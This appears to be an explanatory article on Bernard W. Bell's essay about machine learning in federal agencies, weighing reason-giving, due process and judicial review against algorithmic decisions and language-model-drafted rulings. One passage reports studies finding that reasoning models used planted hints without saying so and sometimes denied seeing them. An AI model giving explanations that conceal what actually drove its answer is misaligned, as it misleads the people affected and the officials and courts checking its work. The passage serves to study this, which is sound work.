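# Bernard W. Bell on due process, reason-giving and accountability when agencies use AI

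## Bell's 2021 essay and the law it relies on

Bernard W. Bell is an American scholar of administrative law, which governs how government agencies make rules, decide cases and answer to the courts. He has taught at Rutgers since 1994. Earlier he clerked for Justice Byron White at the Supreme Court and litigated civil cases for the federal government in New York, according to his faculty biography, Rutgers Law School's *Bernard Bell*. He has long been interested in open government. He studied the Government in the Sunshine Act as a consultant to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), the federal body that studies agency procedure and recommends improvements. His author page, The Regulatory Review's *Bernard W. Bell*, also lists an article on how agencies disclose their legal materials, a subject close to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public access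 to agency records.

Bell sets out his views on artificial intelligence mainly in one essay, *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (2021), published in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He asks whether machine learning, software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer has written, can help agencies exercise their coercive powers as well as sort mail and run traffic lights. He is cautious. Machine learning could make agencies' decisions more uniform and their rules more precise, but it tends to produce results that nobody can fully explain, and agencies are expected to explain their actions under American administrative law.

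Bell's essay is almost entirely about predictive tools, meaning software that scores, sorts or flags. He wrote it before agencies took up large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Eleven agencies' reported uses of generative AI, which includes those models, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, according to *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) by GAO, Congress's audit office.

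### The legal background

Administrative lawyers divide the coercive work of agencies into enforcement, adjudication and rulemaking. In enforcement, an agency monitors the people and firms it regulates for violations and seeks penalties. No agency can pursue every violation, so the law largely lets agencies choose their targets. As Bell notes, the law also does not generally treat the burden of a fruitless investigation as a harm. A tool that only suggests whom to investigate therefore receives much less legal scrutiny than one that decides a case.

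In adjudication, an agency decides one party's rights, benefits, licence or liability, such as a veteran's pension, an immigrant's status or a civil fine. Some agencies decide so many cases that they have to simplify. Bell compares them to car insurers. In court, liability for a crash depends on whether each driver behaved reasonably, which requires close questioning of every witness. Insurers settling claims in bulk look at who broke the traffic laws, an imperfect but efficient substitute. Once an agency has reduced its work to a similar routine, that work is an obvious candidate for automation.

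In rulemaking, an agency issues general rules, usually after publishing a proposal and taking public comments. This procedure, called notice and comment, can require the agency to sort through thousands of submissions.

The main statute is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which sets the tests that courts apply when someone challenges an agency's action. If the agency decided a case on a formal hearing record, the court looks for "substantial evidence", meaning enough evidence in that record for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion. For rules and less formal adjudications, the court asks whether the action was "arbitrary and capricious", which comes down to whether the agency explained it reasonably. Both tests are deferential, so the judge does not ask whether the agency found the best answer. But an agency can lose a case it might have won on the merits because it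 failed to give adequate reasons, so relying on an unexplained algorithm is a legal risk.

Procedural due process is a separate, constitutional protection. It requires government to use fair procedure, such as notice and a chance to be heard, before it takes a person's liberty or property. Bell bases his argument on the APA and the general principles of administrative law rather than on due process. In *Government by Algorithm*, a study of federal agencies that ACUS commissioned, Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020) similarly judged that administrative law was more likely to shape agencies' use of AI than the constitutional constraints that much of the debate had focused on.

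A legislative rule has the force of law, so breaking it is itself unlawful. What Bell calls a guidance rule directs staff or advises the public but lacks that force. He illustrates the difference with octane ratings on gas pumps. Congress has given the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) power to stop unfair and deceptive trade practices. Suppose the FTC concludes from consumer research that a gas station deceives drivers when it fails to post octane ratings. If the FTC puts this in a guidance rule, it must still prove deception each time it takes a station to court, and the owner can reply that the customers were not confused. If it issues a legislative rule requiring the ratings, it need only show that they were missing, and the owner can no longer use that defence.

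Bell observes that a legislative rule already resembles an algorithm in this respect. The lawmaker ties a trait (no posted rating) to a harm (deceived drivers) and accepts that the link will sometimes fail. The FTC can explain why the link should hold, since a driver who cannot see the rating may buy the wrong fuel. A machine-made rule may lack such an explanation.

### Opaque and nonintuitive

With older government software, programmers modelled reality and wrote the rules, and the computer carried them out. Machine learning depends much less on programmers because it searches the data for associations they did not put there. It finds correlations, which allow it to predict one thing from another without establishing that either causes the other. Bell gives the example of an algorithm that predicts which style of shoe a person prefers from the fruit they buy for breakfast, though nobody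 supposes that the fruit influences the choice of shoes.

Bell takes the example from Selbst and Barocas (2018), who quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*. They use it to distinguish two traits that Bell names separately but also groups under the label "black box".

An algorithm is opaque when even its maker, who knows the inputs and outputs, cannot fully explain how it gets from one to the other. Selbst and Barocas call this "inscrutable" and attribute it to complexity. A person can work through a model in their head if it has two variables and the result rises steadily with each, but not if it has hundreds of variables and some effects reverse direction while others jump abruptly. A correlation is nonintuitive when it predicts well but no one can see why the two things should be connected. Even a short, fully visible rule can rest on such a correlation,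 such as one that advertises loafers to everyone who buys grapefruit.

So fixing one trait can leave the other in place. Software that ranks the variables behind a prediction may make an opaque model easier to read, but the reader may learn only that grapefruit mattered a great deal. Conversely, engineers could restrict a medical model to measurements that any doctor would think relevant, but with several hundred of them interacting, the model could still be impossible to follow. Engstrom and colleagues expected progress in "explainable AI" to ease some of these worries over time, but they warned that even a rule data scientists have spelled out in full may not "tell a coherent story about the world as humans understand it".

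Selbst and Barocas also question the complaint that machine learning finds correlations instead of causes, because causes can be just as strange. A person's behavior on a given day may depend on mood, sleep and food as well as rational choice, and a careful experiment can reveal a causal link as unexpected as any correlation in a database. They argue that critics of "mere correlation" actually object to correlations that do not fit a familiar causal story. This point has some force against Bell, who shifts between asking for a cause and asking for an intuitive connection. When he discusses agency rules, though, he allows that either might be enough.

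### What a finer rule would gain

Bell takes the benefits of algorithms seriously, and they address real complaints about bureaucracy. Line officials, the lower-level employees who decide individual cases or carry out enforcement, can reach different results on similar files, and some quietly resist the policy of the agency's leaders. Agencies fight this with training, written rules and internal review, which means doing part of the work twice. An algorithm that handles every file the same way would remove much of the variation. But leaders would also have to manage a new group, the data specialists who choose the training data and adjust the model. Bell suspects that leaders without technical knowledge may find these specialists harder to control than the officials they replaced.

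Written rules cover some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones, and simpler rules do so more often. Bell's example is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule, in force from 1960, that barred people from piloting airliners once they turned 60. The risk of a heart attack rises with age, but many pilots over 60 have a far lower risk than many under 60.

The age rule grounds a healthy pilot of 61 and lets a colleague of 58 with early heart disease fly, and it may be wrong about both on the danger it was meant to address. A rule that combined age with blood pressure and the results of heart tests could get both right. Each relevant factor divides the pilots into smaller groups with more similar risk, so fewer safe pilots lose their jobs and fewer risky ones keep them. An algorithm can write and apply a rule with hundreds of factors, which people cannot do, so Bell thinks there should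 be fewer wrong decisions.

The rule's history fits the example imperfectly. In the Federal Register (1995), the government's official journal, the FAA explained why it had adopted the age limit in December 1959. It had found that sudden incapacity from heart attacks and strokes could not "be predicted accurately as to any specific individual" with the tests then available. It had also worried about declines that are harder to measure, such as slower reasoning in an emergency. Airline pilots already needed a first-class medical certificate, so the age limit covered risks that doctors could not detect. In 1981, a National Institute on Aging panel reexamined the question and found no medical or performance test that could identify the dangerous pilots.

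The FAA then considered letting a selected group of older pilots keep flying airliners so that it could collect data on them. It dropped the idea in 1984 because it had no valid test for choosing the group. A study in 1993 found no sign that accident rates rose as airline pilots approached sixty, but it had no data on scheduled airline pilots past that age, because the rule itself had prevented anyone from collecting the evidence needed for a better rule.

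This matters for machine learning, which can learn only from recorded cases. Bell writes that case-by-case decisions from medical records would "surely" have produced a more calibrated result, which looks too confident for 1960. His broader point, that a rule with more health factors would ground fewer safe pilots, is sound once the data exist. Congress ended the dispute without refining the rule in this way. The FAA later recorded that a statute raised the age limit from 60 to 65 in December 2007.

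Bell adds his own condition, that circumstances do not change fundamentally. Agencies leave line officials some discretion partly because rule-writers cannot foresee everything or quantify every factor that matters. An algorithm can at least adjust as new data arrive, whereas legislative rules are notoriously slow to amend. But he expects judges to be uncomfortable with a decision rule that changes out of public view, without the notice and comment an agency would need to change a written rule.

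### Three principles and a prediction

Bell weighs these gains against three principles of administrative law. First, agencies should judge people individually, by criteria they have announced. Second, a regulation needs a rational link between its means and its end. Third, outsiders must be able to review agency decisions, and the process must be open to the public. Opacity strains the first and third principles because criteria that can't be stated can't be announced or reviewed. Nonintuitive correlations undermine the second most. He works through these conflicts using examples that range from Social Security disability claims to a hypothetical rule that would license truck drivers partly by credit score.

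Bell concludes that the tension will, "at least for now", constrain agencies' most ambitious uses of AI. He is predicting what courts, Congress and the public will tolerate, and he hedges, remarking that technology "tends to make fools of those who venture predictions". He does not say exactly which uses count as ambitious, but he seems to be contrasting them with the modest uses he could already see, in which software helped an official who still made the decision.

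He based that picture on a study by Engstrom and colleagues, who searched public sources in 2019 for signs of machine learning at the 142 largest federal agencies outside the military and intelligence services. They found 157 uses, including planned ones, at 64 agencies, or 45 percent of the total. Only a third were fully deployed. About 71 percent relied on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples whose right answers they already know. Bell reports that agencies largely used "human-supervised" algorithms, which could suggest that officials oversaw them, but the 71 percent figure refers only to how developers trained the models. The study's detailed accounts of particular agencies support his further statement that the results generally assisted human deciders. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, staff review what the software flags before they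 act on it.

Agencies' use of AI has grown a good deal since then. They reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025 to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that compiles the federal inventory, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That total isn't directly comparable with the earlier study's 157, which included only uses of machine learning for core agency functions, and only those that outsiders could find. The 2025 count also has gaps, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report common commercial products in consolidated form.

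Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) analyzed the inventories and found that agencies classed 445 of the 2025 uses as "high-impact", a label for AI that serves as the principal basis for an outcome. These uses are closer to Bell's subject than the inventories as a whole. Among those already deployed, more than 85 percent lacked some of the information on risk controls that OMB requires agencies to provide.

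## Testing an automated decision about one person

Bell's objections to automated adjudication amount to three questions that a lawyer or judge could ask about a particular case. Does the outcome depend on a prediction or on something that has already happened? Is the agency applying the standard it announced? Can a court understand the reasons for the decision? The questions follow the order of his argument, though he does not present them as a checklist.

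### Predictions and past events

Courts mostly decide what happened. Agencies do this too, but many of their decisions are forecasts. An agency that licenses a pilot is judging whether that person will fly safely. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) handles disputes between employers and unions. When a worker complains of being punished for union activity, which the law calls an unfair labor practice, the board has to find out what the employer did and why. Bell thinks machine learning suits the licensing decision but not the labor case.

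Bell explains the difference with a screensaver that is blue 90 percent of the time. If someone asks what color it will be tomorrow, blue is a good answer. But if someone asks whether it was blue at 9:33 last night, and a witness was looking at the screen then, it would be odd to ignore the witness and rely on the 90 percent figure. The general pattern gives the same answer whether or not the screen was blue, so it can't show that last night was an exception.

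Bell makes the same point about toxic torts, which are lawsuits over injuries from harmful substances. Studies may show that a chemical raises the rate of a disease among people exposed to it, which is enough to estimate the danger to a population. But a court has to decide whether the chemical caused a particular plaintiff's illness, and some of the people exposed would have fallen ill anyway.

The screensaver example comes from *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) by Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who draws a narrower lesson from it. He thinks the difference matters mainly for deterrence, because people have less reason to behave well if the government punishes them for what others like them usually do. But deterrence is the government's interest, he argues, so the individual has no grounds to object. This conclusion seems hasty, because an employer fined for a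 firing that never took place has its own grounds to object, whether or not the fine deters others.

Huq is more persuasive when he points out that algorithms need not be limited to statistics about populations. A model could take the witness's statement as an input. It would then have to assess whether the witness was right, and Bell doubted in 2021 that algorithms could help much with that. He wrote that it is unclear what the data would be when two people give different accounts of a conversation.

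A claim for Social Security disability benefits involves both kinds of question. The Social Security Administration (SSA) decides these claims in five steps. It asks whether the applicant is doing substantial paid work, whether she has a severe impairment, and whether that impairment matches or equals one on an official list of qualifying conditions. If the list does not settle the claim, the agency asks whether she can still do her past work and, if she can't, whether she could do other work that exists in the national economy. Bell describes the last step as a prediction. The agency made it routine with a 1978 grid that gives a yes or no for each combination of age, education and exertional capacity (how much physical effort the person can manage).

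Suppose a 54-year-old warehouse worker has a back injury. A model trained on many people's work histories might do well at the last step of deciding her case. But someone first has to decide how much she can lift, and her doctor and the agency's doctor may disagree. Statistics about other people with back injuries are relevant but cannot settle that question. The prediction depends on findings about her, so an error in them would carry through to the result.

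### The announced standard

Bell bases his second objection on *Allentown Mack v. NLRB* (1998), a Supreme Court labor case. In 1990 Mack Trucks sold its branch in Allentown, Pennsylvania, to a company formed by several of the branch's managers. The new company hired 32 of the 45 employees. When their union asked it to bargain, the company refused, saying it doubted that most of the workers still supported the union. It then held a secret poll, which the union lost 19 to 13. Under the announced standard of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), an employer could hold such a poll only if it already had a "good faith reasonable doubt" about the union's majority. The Board found that the company had not shown such a doubt and ordered it to bargain.

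The Supreme Court accepted the standard as rational but rejected the Board's finding, according to the opinion on FindLaw. The Board had in effect conceded that seven workers did not support the union. For the union to have a majority, the other 25 would have had to favor it by at least 17 to 8. Yet a mechanic had told a manager that the whole night shift opposed the union, and a union shop steward had said that it would lose a vote. The Board gave these statements no weight, partly because nobody had shown how the two men knew what their coworkers thought. But the company needed only to show a reasonable doubt about the union's majority, and the Court thought the statements would make anyone doubt it. The Board's objection might have been a good one if the company had needed to prove that the union had lost its majority.

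The Board replied that it had regularly rejected evidence of this kind, but the Court held that consistency was no defense. The Board could openly adopt a stricter rule, which courts could then review, but it could not announce one standard and apply another. Its own hearing officers would not know which to follow, and judges could not tell what they were reviewing. The Court said that in reasoned decision-making "the rule announced is the rule applied". Four justices dissented from this part of the ruling. Justice Breyer complained that the majority had dropped the word "objective" from the Board's test and so turned a technical phrase into an everyday one.

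Bell argues that a learned model does what the Court condemned, creating a standard different from the announced one and applying it consistently and out of sight. He slightly overstates the precedent when he writes that the Board in practice required employers to prove that the union had lost its majority. The company alleged this, and the Court found the Board's denial unconvincing but decided the case without settling the point. The opinion still contains the principle he needs.

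The principle may not cover every learned model, because a standard is different from the evidence that someone meets it. Suppose an agency announces that it will license pilots who are unlikely to have accidents, and it trains a model on records of which pilots later had them. The model may use strange clues, but it uses them to predict accidents, which is what the agency said it would consider. The strange clues may be a problem for other reasons, but they do not by themselves mean that the agency has secretly changed its standard. Even in *Allentown Mack*, the Court allowed the Board to be skeptical of secondhand reports if it judged them by logic and circumstances and not by a blanket rule.

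Bell's argument is much stronger when a model learns from past decisions, because the model then predicts what officials would have decided, including the effects of any unannounced habits. Those effects can be large. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, cites a study of the fifteen most active judges in one SSA office, whose rates of granting benefits ranged from less than 10 percent to over 90 percent. A model trained on their files would learn a blend of their standards that no regulation contains. Under *Allentown Mack*, applying that blend with perfect consistency would not make it lawful. But the same figures are also a problem for anyone who prefers the human judges, because unless their cases were very different, they can't all have been applying the announced standard either.

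In the warehouse worker's case, such a model might count her few doctor visits against her, because past applicants with few visits usually lost. Few visits could mean that her injury is mild, or that she had no insurance. The model might also learn that applicants from her hearing office tend to lose, which has no bearing on whether she can work. She can find the grid entry for her age, education and capacity and object if the agency misread it. To test an opaque model, her lawyer could ask the agency to rerun her file with only the hearing office changed. If the result changed, the agency would be applying something other than its announced standard.

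The SSA tools that Bell describes mostly avoid this problem because they do not make the decision. One estimates the probability of an award and moves claims likely to succeed to the front of the queue, but an administrative law judge still decides each claim. Another, Insight, checks draft decisions for errors, including citations to nonexistent regulations and misuse of the grid. Insight supports the principle in *Allentown Mack* because it can catch a judge who departs from the published rule.

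### Reasons a court can follow

Even if a model applies the right standard, the agency may have to defend the result in court. In a close case, the record might support either outcome. Bell asks whether a court should then reverse only machine decisions that are "clearly erroneous". The warehouse worker's case could easily be close. A court that took this approach would offer her very little, because it could confirm that her record could support a denial without learning why the agency denied her.

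Some scholars have suggested that courts review the process behind an algorithm instead of its individual results. Bell sees the attraction but wonders how judges, who are not experts and may dislike technology, would do this. He compares their position to that of judges after Congress created agencies to regulate complex scientific subjects and gave other agencies more power to make rules. Courts responded with "hard-look" review, checking that the agency had considered the relevant factors, ignored irrelevant ones and let the public take part. Judge David Bazelon argued in 1976 that judges who could not weigh technical evidence themselves would do better to examine the agency's procedures. Bell does not say whether the same approach would work for algorithms.

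Hard-look review would probably work for some things. A judge can ask where the training data came from, how the agency tested the model, and whether the model makes more errors about older applicants. A judge can also ask for a list of the inputs and object to the use of the hearing office as one of them. But hard-look review depends on the agency being able to say how it took each factor into account, and with an opaque model it may be unable to say how much the worker's medical records counted against her.

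Coglianese, who directs a program on regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks existing law requires less than this. An official who fines a food company for storing perishable food too warm must show that the thermometer is accurate, but need not explain how it works. Similarly, he argues, an agency could describe the type of algorithm and its purpose, and show that it performs at least as well as the current process. The agency could test this by running the algorithm on randomly chosen cases that officials also decide in the usual way, then having experts study the disagreements. He adds that the Supreme Court has told judges to be especially deferential when agencies make predictions at the frontiers of science.

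This is a serious answer to Bell, and it may well describe what courts will do. But the thermometer is a weak comparison for disability claims, because anyone can check a thermometer against another one. A disability algorithm is usually checked against human judges' decisions, and the grant rates Coglianese cites suggest that those decisions are a poor measure of the right answer. Expert panels would help. Even so, a low overall error rate would satisfy an auditor more than the warehouse worker, who wants to know whether her own claim was decided correctly.

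### What due process would add

Bell makes no argument under the Due Process Clause and does not apply *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), although that case was itself about disability benefits. *Mathews* set out the Supreme Court's main test for how much procedure the Constitution requires. Under it, a court weighs the private interest at stake, the risk of error together with the chance that more procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including its costs.

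Several of his points would matter to that balance, though he doesn't apply them to it himself. His claim that finer criteria mean fewer wrong decisions would support the agency's side, as would any savings from needing fewer officials. His screensaver example would support the applicant's side. If a general pattern can't reveal its own exceptions, a hearing where she can describe her injury may catch errors that the algorithm cannot. The algorithm's opacity would also support her side, because it is hard for her to contest a decision when nobody can state the reasons for it.

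Coglianese applies the *Mathews* test and expects machine learning to pass easily because it should make fewer errors at lower cost. That is plausible for a whole program, but courts applying *Mathews* must also consider whether a hearing would add something to the algorithm, and his argument is less relevant to that question. He thinks the test leaves out something important, namely that people want someone to listen to them. He would have courts develop a right to "human empathy", in which officials give time and help to people affected by automated decisions, but not a right to have a human make the decision.

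Huq also rejects a general right to a human decision. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official looked into it and found the mistake. Huq still argues against giving everyone access to such an official, because people with money and knowledge are more likely to appeal, some who do not qualify will win, and human reviewers make new errors. He would rather correct the data or the model for everyone, and he suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision."

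Bell never claims a right to a human decision, and Huq accepts that machine learning is unsuited to many disputes that go to trial, because those disputes involve ethical judgments. They disagree mainly about reasons. Huq argues that people build the reasons into an algorithm when they choose its goal and training data, and that government often acts without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. This argument works well against a general moral right to reasons but less well against Bell, who relies on the APA's specific requirements for agencies. The designers' reasons also explain why the agency uses the system, but the worker is asking why her claim was denied.

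### Written reasons from language models

Unlike the predictive tools Bell wrote about, a language model can read a transcript and write an opinion, which weakens his point that testimony is not usable data. Nevada has built such a system for unemployment appeals. The state holds the hearing by video and transcribes it, then the software compares the transcript with earlier cases and the law and recommends a decision to the human referee, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The state used Google's software to connect an existing model to a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*.

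In March 2026 Nevada was about to start using the system after long delays over accuracy, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. Officials said it could produce a ruling in five minutes, while a person takes between ten minutes and several hours. The referee's check would add 10 to 30 minutes. In tests on old appeals, the system had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed information in the documents, but the agency's director said these problems were fixed. The contract required nine in ten of the system's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers. An opinion piece in the same outlet, *Wrong answers, faster*, says the state has since started using it.

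Even with a 90 percent target, many rulings could be wrong if referees approve drafts too readily, a concern raised by a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. The target also measures whether the decision is right, not whether the tool can tell which of two witnesses to believe. So a model can now write a decision about conflicting testimony, but the system doesn't show that it resolves the conflict well. Federal officials are publicly more cautious. The Department of Veterans Affairs said in July 2026 that AI would not replace the people who process its claims (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). A member of Congress said that some of the department's employees had reported incorrect information from its claims technology.

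A well-written draft meets part of Bell's demand because it states a rule, cites evidence and gives a judge something to check against the record. If it says that a worker quit without good cause, but the transcript shows that the employer fired her, the court can see the mistake. But the draft may not describe what produced the result, and good prose makes that harder to notice. *Allentown Mack* forbids an opinion that recites the announced standard when something else determined the outcome.

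Researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that favors one answer, to test whether a model uses the hint without mentioning it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Both models are now old, and the hints were artificial. However, *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes similar results from earlier work, in which models denied seeing hints that had demonstrably influenced their answers.

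Other evidence is more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment in which stated reasoning was substantially more faithful in models trained to reason before answering than in comparable models without that training. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research finding that stated reasoning also tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. A complicated benefits case might therefore produce a more faithful explanation than a simple one, although nobody appears to have shown this for real appeals.

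An explanation can also be true but inadequate. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) found that language models' explanations of denials failed even when the rules were fully visible. If two rules each bar an applicant, a notice that names only one is accurate, but the applicant could fix that problem and be denied again. The same paper cites a 2026 benchmark in which evaluators did little better than chance at spotting incomplete justifications for rule-based decisions. This is worrying for any system that relies on a referee to check the draft.

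Changing the facts of a case and seeing whether the result changes may reveal more than reading the stated reasons. *Judge AI* (2026) did this with a simulated appeal, varying how sympathetic the defendant was and how strongly precedent favored one side. How sympathetic the defendant was had no legal relevance, but it influenced the human judges and not the language models, so the models followed the announced law more closely on that factor.

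## Testing a rule built on a machine-found correlation

An agency that has been applying a model's hidden standard could publish it. The agency would work out which combinations of traits produce a yes or no from the model, propose them as a legislative rule, take comments, and then apply exactly what it announced, which should satisfy *Allentown Mack*. Bell thinks a counterintuitive rule of this kind would probably fail anyway, because publishing a correlation does not explain it.

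Bell imagines a model showing that accidents among long-haul truck drivers correlate with the drivers' credit scores, certain genomic markers (variations in their DNA) and a family history of alcohol abuse. The agency turns these correlations into a grid, much like the one for disability claims, and grants or withdraws licences according to the box each driver falls in. The rule is no longer opaque, since any driver can look up the answer, but it is still nonintuitive.

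### Why a correlation may not be enough

Bell's main authority is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the leading Supreme Court case on arbitrary-and-capricious review. The federal highway safety agency had repealed a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. The Court found the repeal arbitrary, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. Under *State Farm*, an agency acts arbitrarily if it ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence.

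Bell notes that even Congress is supposed to have a rational basis for connecting the trait a statute targets with the harm it aims to prevent, although courts rarely strike down a statute for lacking one. He cites a footnote in *State Farm* for the view that courts expect more of agencies. He therefore thinks courts will "surely" demand either an intuitive link between credit scores and dangerous driving or a causal one, even if it is surprising. Without such a link, a factor the model did not measure might explain why drivers with poor credit crash more often.

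Here is an invented example. Of 10,000 drivers, 200 will crash next year, and the grid takes away 1,000 licences.

| Group | Drivers | Would crash | Would not crash | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded by the grid | 1,000 | 60 | 940 | 6.0% |
| Still licensed | 9,000 | 140 | 8,860 | 1.6% |
| All drivers | 10,000 | 200 | 9,800 | 2.0% |

The excluded drivers are almost four times as likely to crash as the rest. If the agency had picked 1,000 drivers at random, it would have caught about 20 of the 200 who will crash, so the grid does much better than chance. But 940 people who would not have crashed lose their work, and most of the drivers who will crash keep their licences.

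These errors do not by themselves make the rule arbitrary. The age limit for airline pilots also grounded many safe pilots, and an appeals court refused to block it. But the FAA could explain why age mattered. A reason like that helps an agency see where the connection fails and what alternatives it has. Suppose drivers in debt take on extra hours and crash because they are tired. A limit on hours would address the danger and let the 940 keep driving. If trucking companies responded to the grid by giving the long shifts to other drivers, those drivers would be tired too, and the grid would prevent far fewer than 60 crashes. The model could predict past crashes very well without revealing any of this.

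### Whether accuracy could count as a reason

Bell says in a note that he disagrees on this point with Coglianese and Lehr's *Regulating by Robot* (2017), a long defence of machine learning in government. He thinks the agency must supply the intuitive or causal link for its rule to survive. But he also cites them for the view that machine learning has limited use in rulemaking, because the rule-maker has to interpret the numbers causally, so the two sides seem closer than his note suggests.

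More recently, in *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, Coglianese gives accuracy a larger role. He repeats that an agency can defend an algorithm by its performance, and adds that deliberately refusing to use one that has proved better than people "would almost certainly prove to be arbitrary and capricious." Crash prediction is a repeatable task, so an agency could test a model's performance by building it from one decade's records and trying it on the next. A correlation that held up across years and companies would be unlikely to be a coincidence, and a deferential judge might well accept it as a rational connection, so Bell's "surely" looks too strong.

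A test of accuracy shows who is likely to crash, but the agency also needs to know what will happen when it takes their licences away. Coglianese himself says that officials must forecast how the alternatives would change outcomes. The agency could try the grid in a few states first and compare total crashes with those elsewhere. A fall in crashes would be evidence that the rule works, even if nobody understood why credit scores mattered. It would be better evidence than an intuitive story, such as that people who are careless with money are careless on the road, because such stories are easy to make up. Bell doesn't discuss such a trial.

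The agency might instead put the grid in a guidance rule. Bell thinks it is "not clear at all" that courts would allow this either.

### Traits, incentives and comments

Bell also objects to the grid because he thinks government rewards and penalties should depend on conduct, not on "accidents of birth". Under the grid, a woman who has driven safely for twenty years could lose her licence because her father drank.

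He cites no legal authority for this, and it is too broad. He suggested improving the pilots' age limit by considering more health factors, but a weak heart is not conduct any more than a genomic marker is. Few people would want a licensing agency to ignore a truck driver's poor eyesight. Poor eyesight is an acceptable ground because it makes driving dangerous, so much of this objection depends on the earlier one about causes. If researchers found that one of the genomic markers caused people to fall asleep suddenly, the case for using it would be much stronger, even though the driver would be no more to blame.

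Credit scores raise a different problem because people can change them. Bell points out that drivers who want to keep their licences will work on their credit, when the agency wants them to work on their driving. This could also make the rule less accurate. If low scores predicted crashes because indebted drivers worked too many hours, a driver might work even more hours to pay off his debt, and the grid would rate him as safer. A rule based on speeding violations gives drivers a better incentive, since the simplest way to improve their record is to slow down.

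Notice and comment may not expose these faults. Suppose the agency says the correlation is valid because it developed the model properly, though nobody knows the reason for the correlation. In Bell's account, a drivers' association that objected would have to prove the correlation was a coincidence or discover the real cause itself. That would leave the public to do the agency's work of explaining the rule. The association would have other options, such as testing the grid on its members' records or proposing a limit on hours, and the agency would have to answer any significant comment. But many of the people affected would have neither the data nor the money for testing.

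A model that keeps learning makes this harder. The published grid might require a credit score of 600, for example, while another year of crash data leads the model to put the cutoff at 640. If the agency followed the model, a driver with a score of 620 would lose her licence under a rule that nobody proposed. Keeping to the grid would mean giving up the ability to adjust quickly, which was one of the attractions of machine learning. To support his expectation that judges will be uneasy, Bell cites *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), in which an appeals court set aside a guidance document because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had used it to change a rule's requirements without notice and comment.

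The agency could ask for comments on the updating procedure itself. Some benefits already rise automatically with inflation under a published formula. Unlike the effect of 3 percent inflation on a payment, however, a retrained model's effect on a particular driver can't be worked out in advance.

### Race and sex as variables

Bell adds that an agency can't use characteristics such as race and sex without a strong justification, and that the justification can't depend on treating a person as typical of a group. Courts apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, when government classifies people by race. The government must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The test for classifications by sex is somewhat easier to meet.

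Coglianese and Lehr argue that a learned model can use race without classifying anyone by it. They say that in the cases courts had decided, race always worked in the same direction for everyone in a group. The University of Michigan, for example, gave twenty points to every undergraduate applicant from an underrepresented minority. In a complex model, the same variable might raise one person's predicted risk and lower another's, depending on the rest of their files. They conclude that such a model should usually escape strict scrutiny unless officials meant to discriminate, though they concede that some judges may instinctively disagree.

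Bell is "far more skeptical". He compares the model to a life expectancy table that uses race, and says that adding many other variables would not make the table constitutional. He has the better argument, at least about a published grid. Coglianese and Lehr rely partly on opacity, reasoning that a court could hardly find intentional discrimination if even the designers can't tell how race affects the results. With a grid, a driver can compare her box with the box for someone of another race who is otherwise identical. If the other driver gets a licence and she does not, she was denied it because of her race, even if race worked in favor of someone else in her group.

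### When a language model drafts the rule

In connection with rulemaking, Bell discussed software that sorted public comments and an EPA model called OMEGA that predicted how carmakers would choose to comply with a proposed emissions standard. He did not write about language models drafting rules, which is a larger role, or about the plans and the court ruling described below.

The new plans are far more ambitious. In the summer of 2025 the Washington Post obtained a proposal from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, to use AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026. According to Ascher and Lewis's *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, DOGE promised to save 93 percent of the working hours. The proposal allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated proposal and a hundredth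 of a second for each public comment. The large number of repeals expected had not appeared when Ascher and Lewis wrote, but officials at the Department of Transportation were reportedly planning to have Google's Gemini draft proposed rules in minutes or even seconds. The EPA has announced a more modest plan to have AI sort comments under human supervision.

An agency must give reasons for repealing a rule, just as it must for making one, as *State Farm* held in reviewing a repeal by the highway safety agency. But a language model can easily produce reasons. It could write several pages on why bad credit leads to bad driving, and the text might satisfy Bell's demand for an intuitive link even if nobody had checked whether the explanation was true. His other demand, for a causal link, is harder to satisfy with prose.

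Coglianese gives the example of a confident-sounding answer he got from ChatGPT, that the EPA should lower its ozone limit from 70 to 60 parts per billion. He thinks the agency could not lawfully base a rule on that answer alone. The agency also could not point to the model's record of success, as it might with crash predictions, because the EPA sets essentially one national standard per pollutant. Officials would have to study the health effects and compare the alternatives, as they do now.

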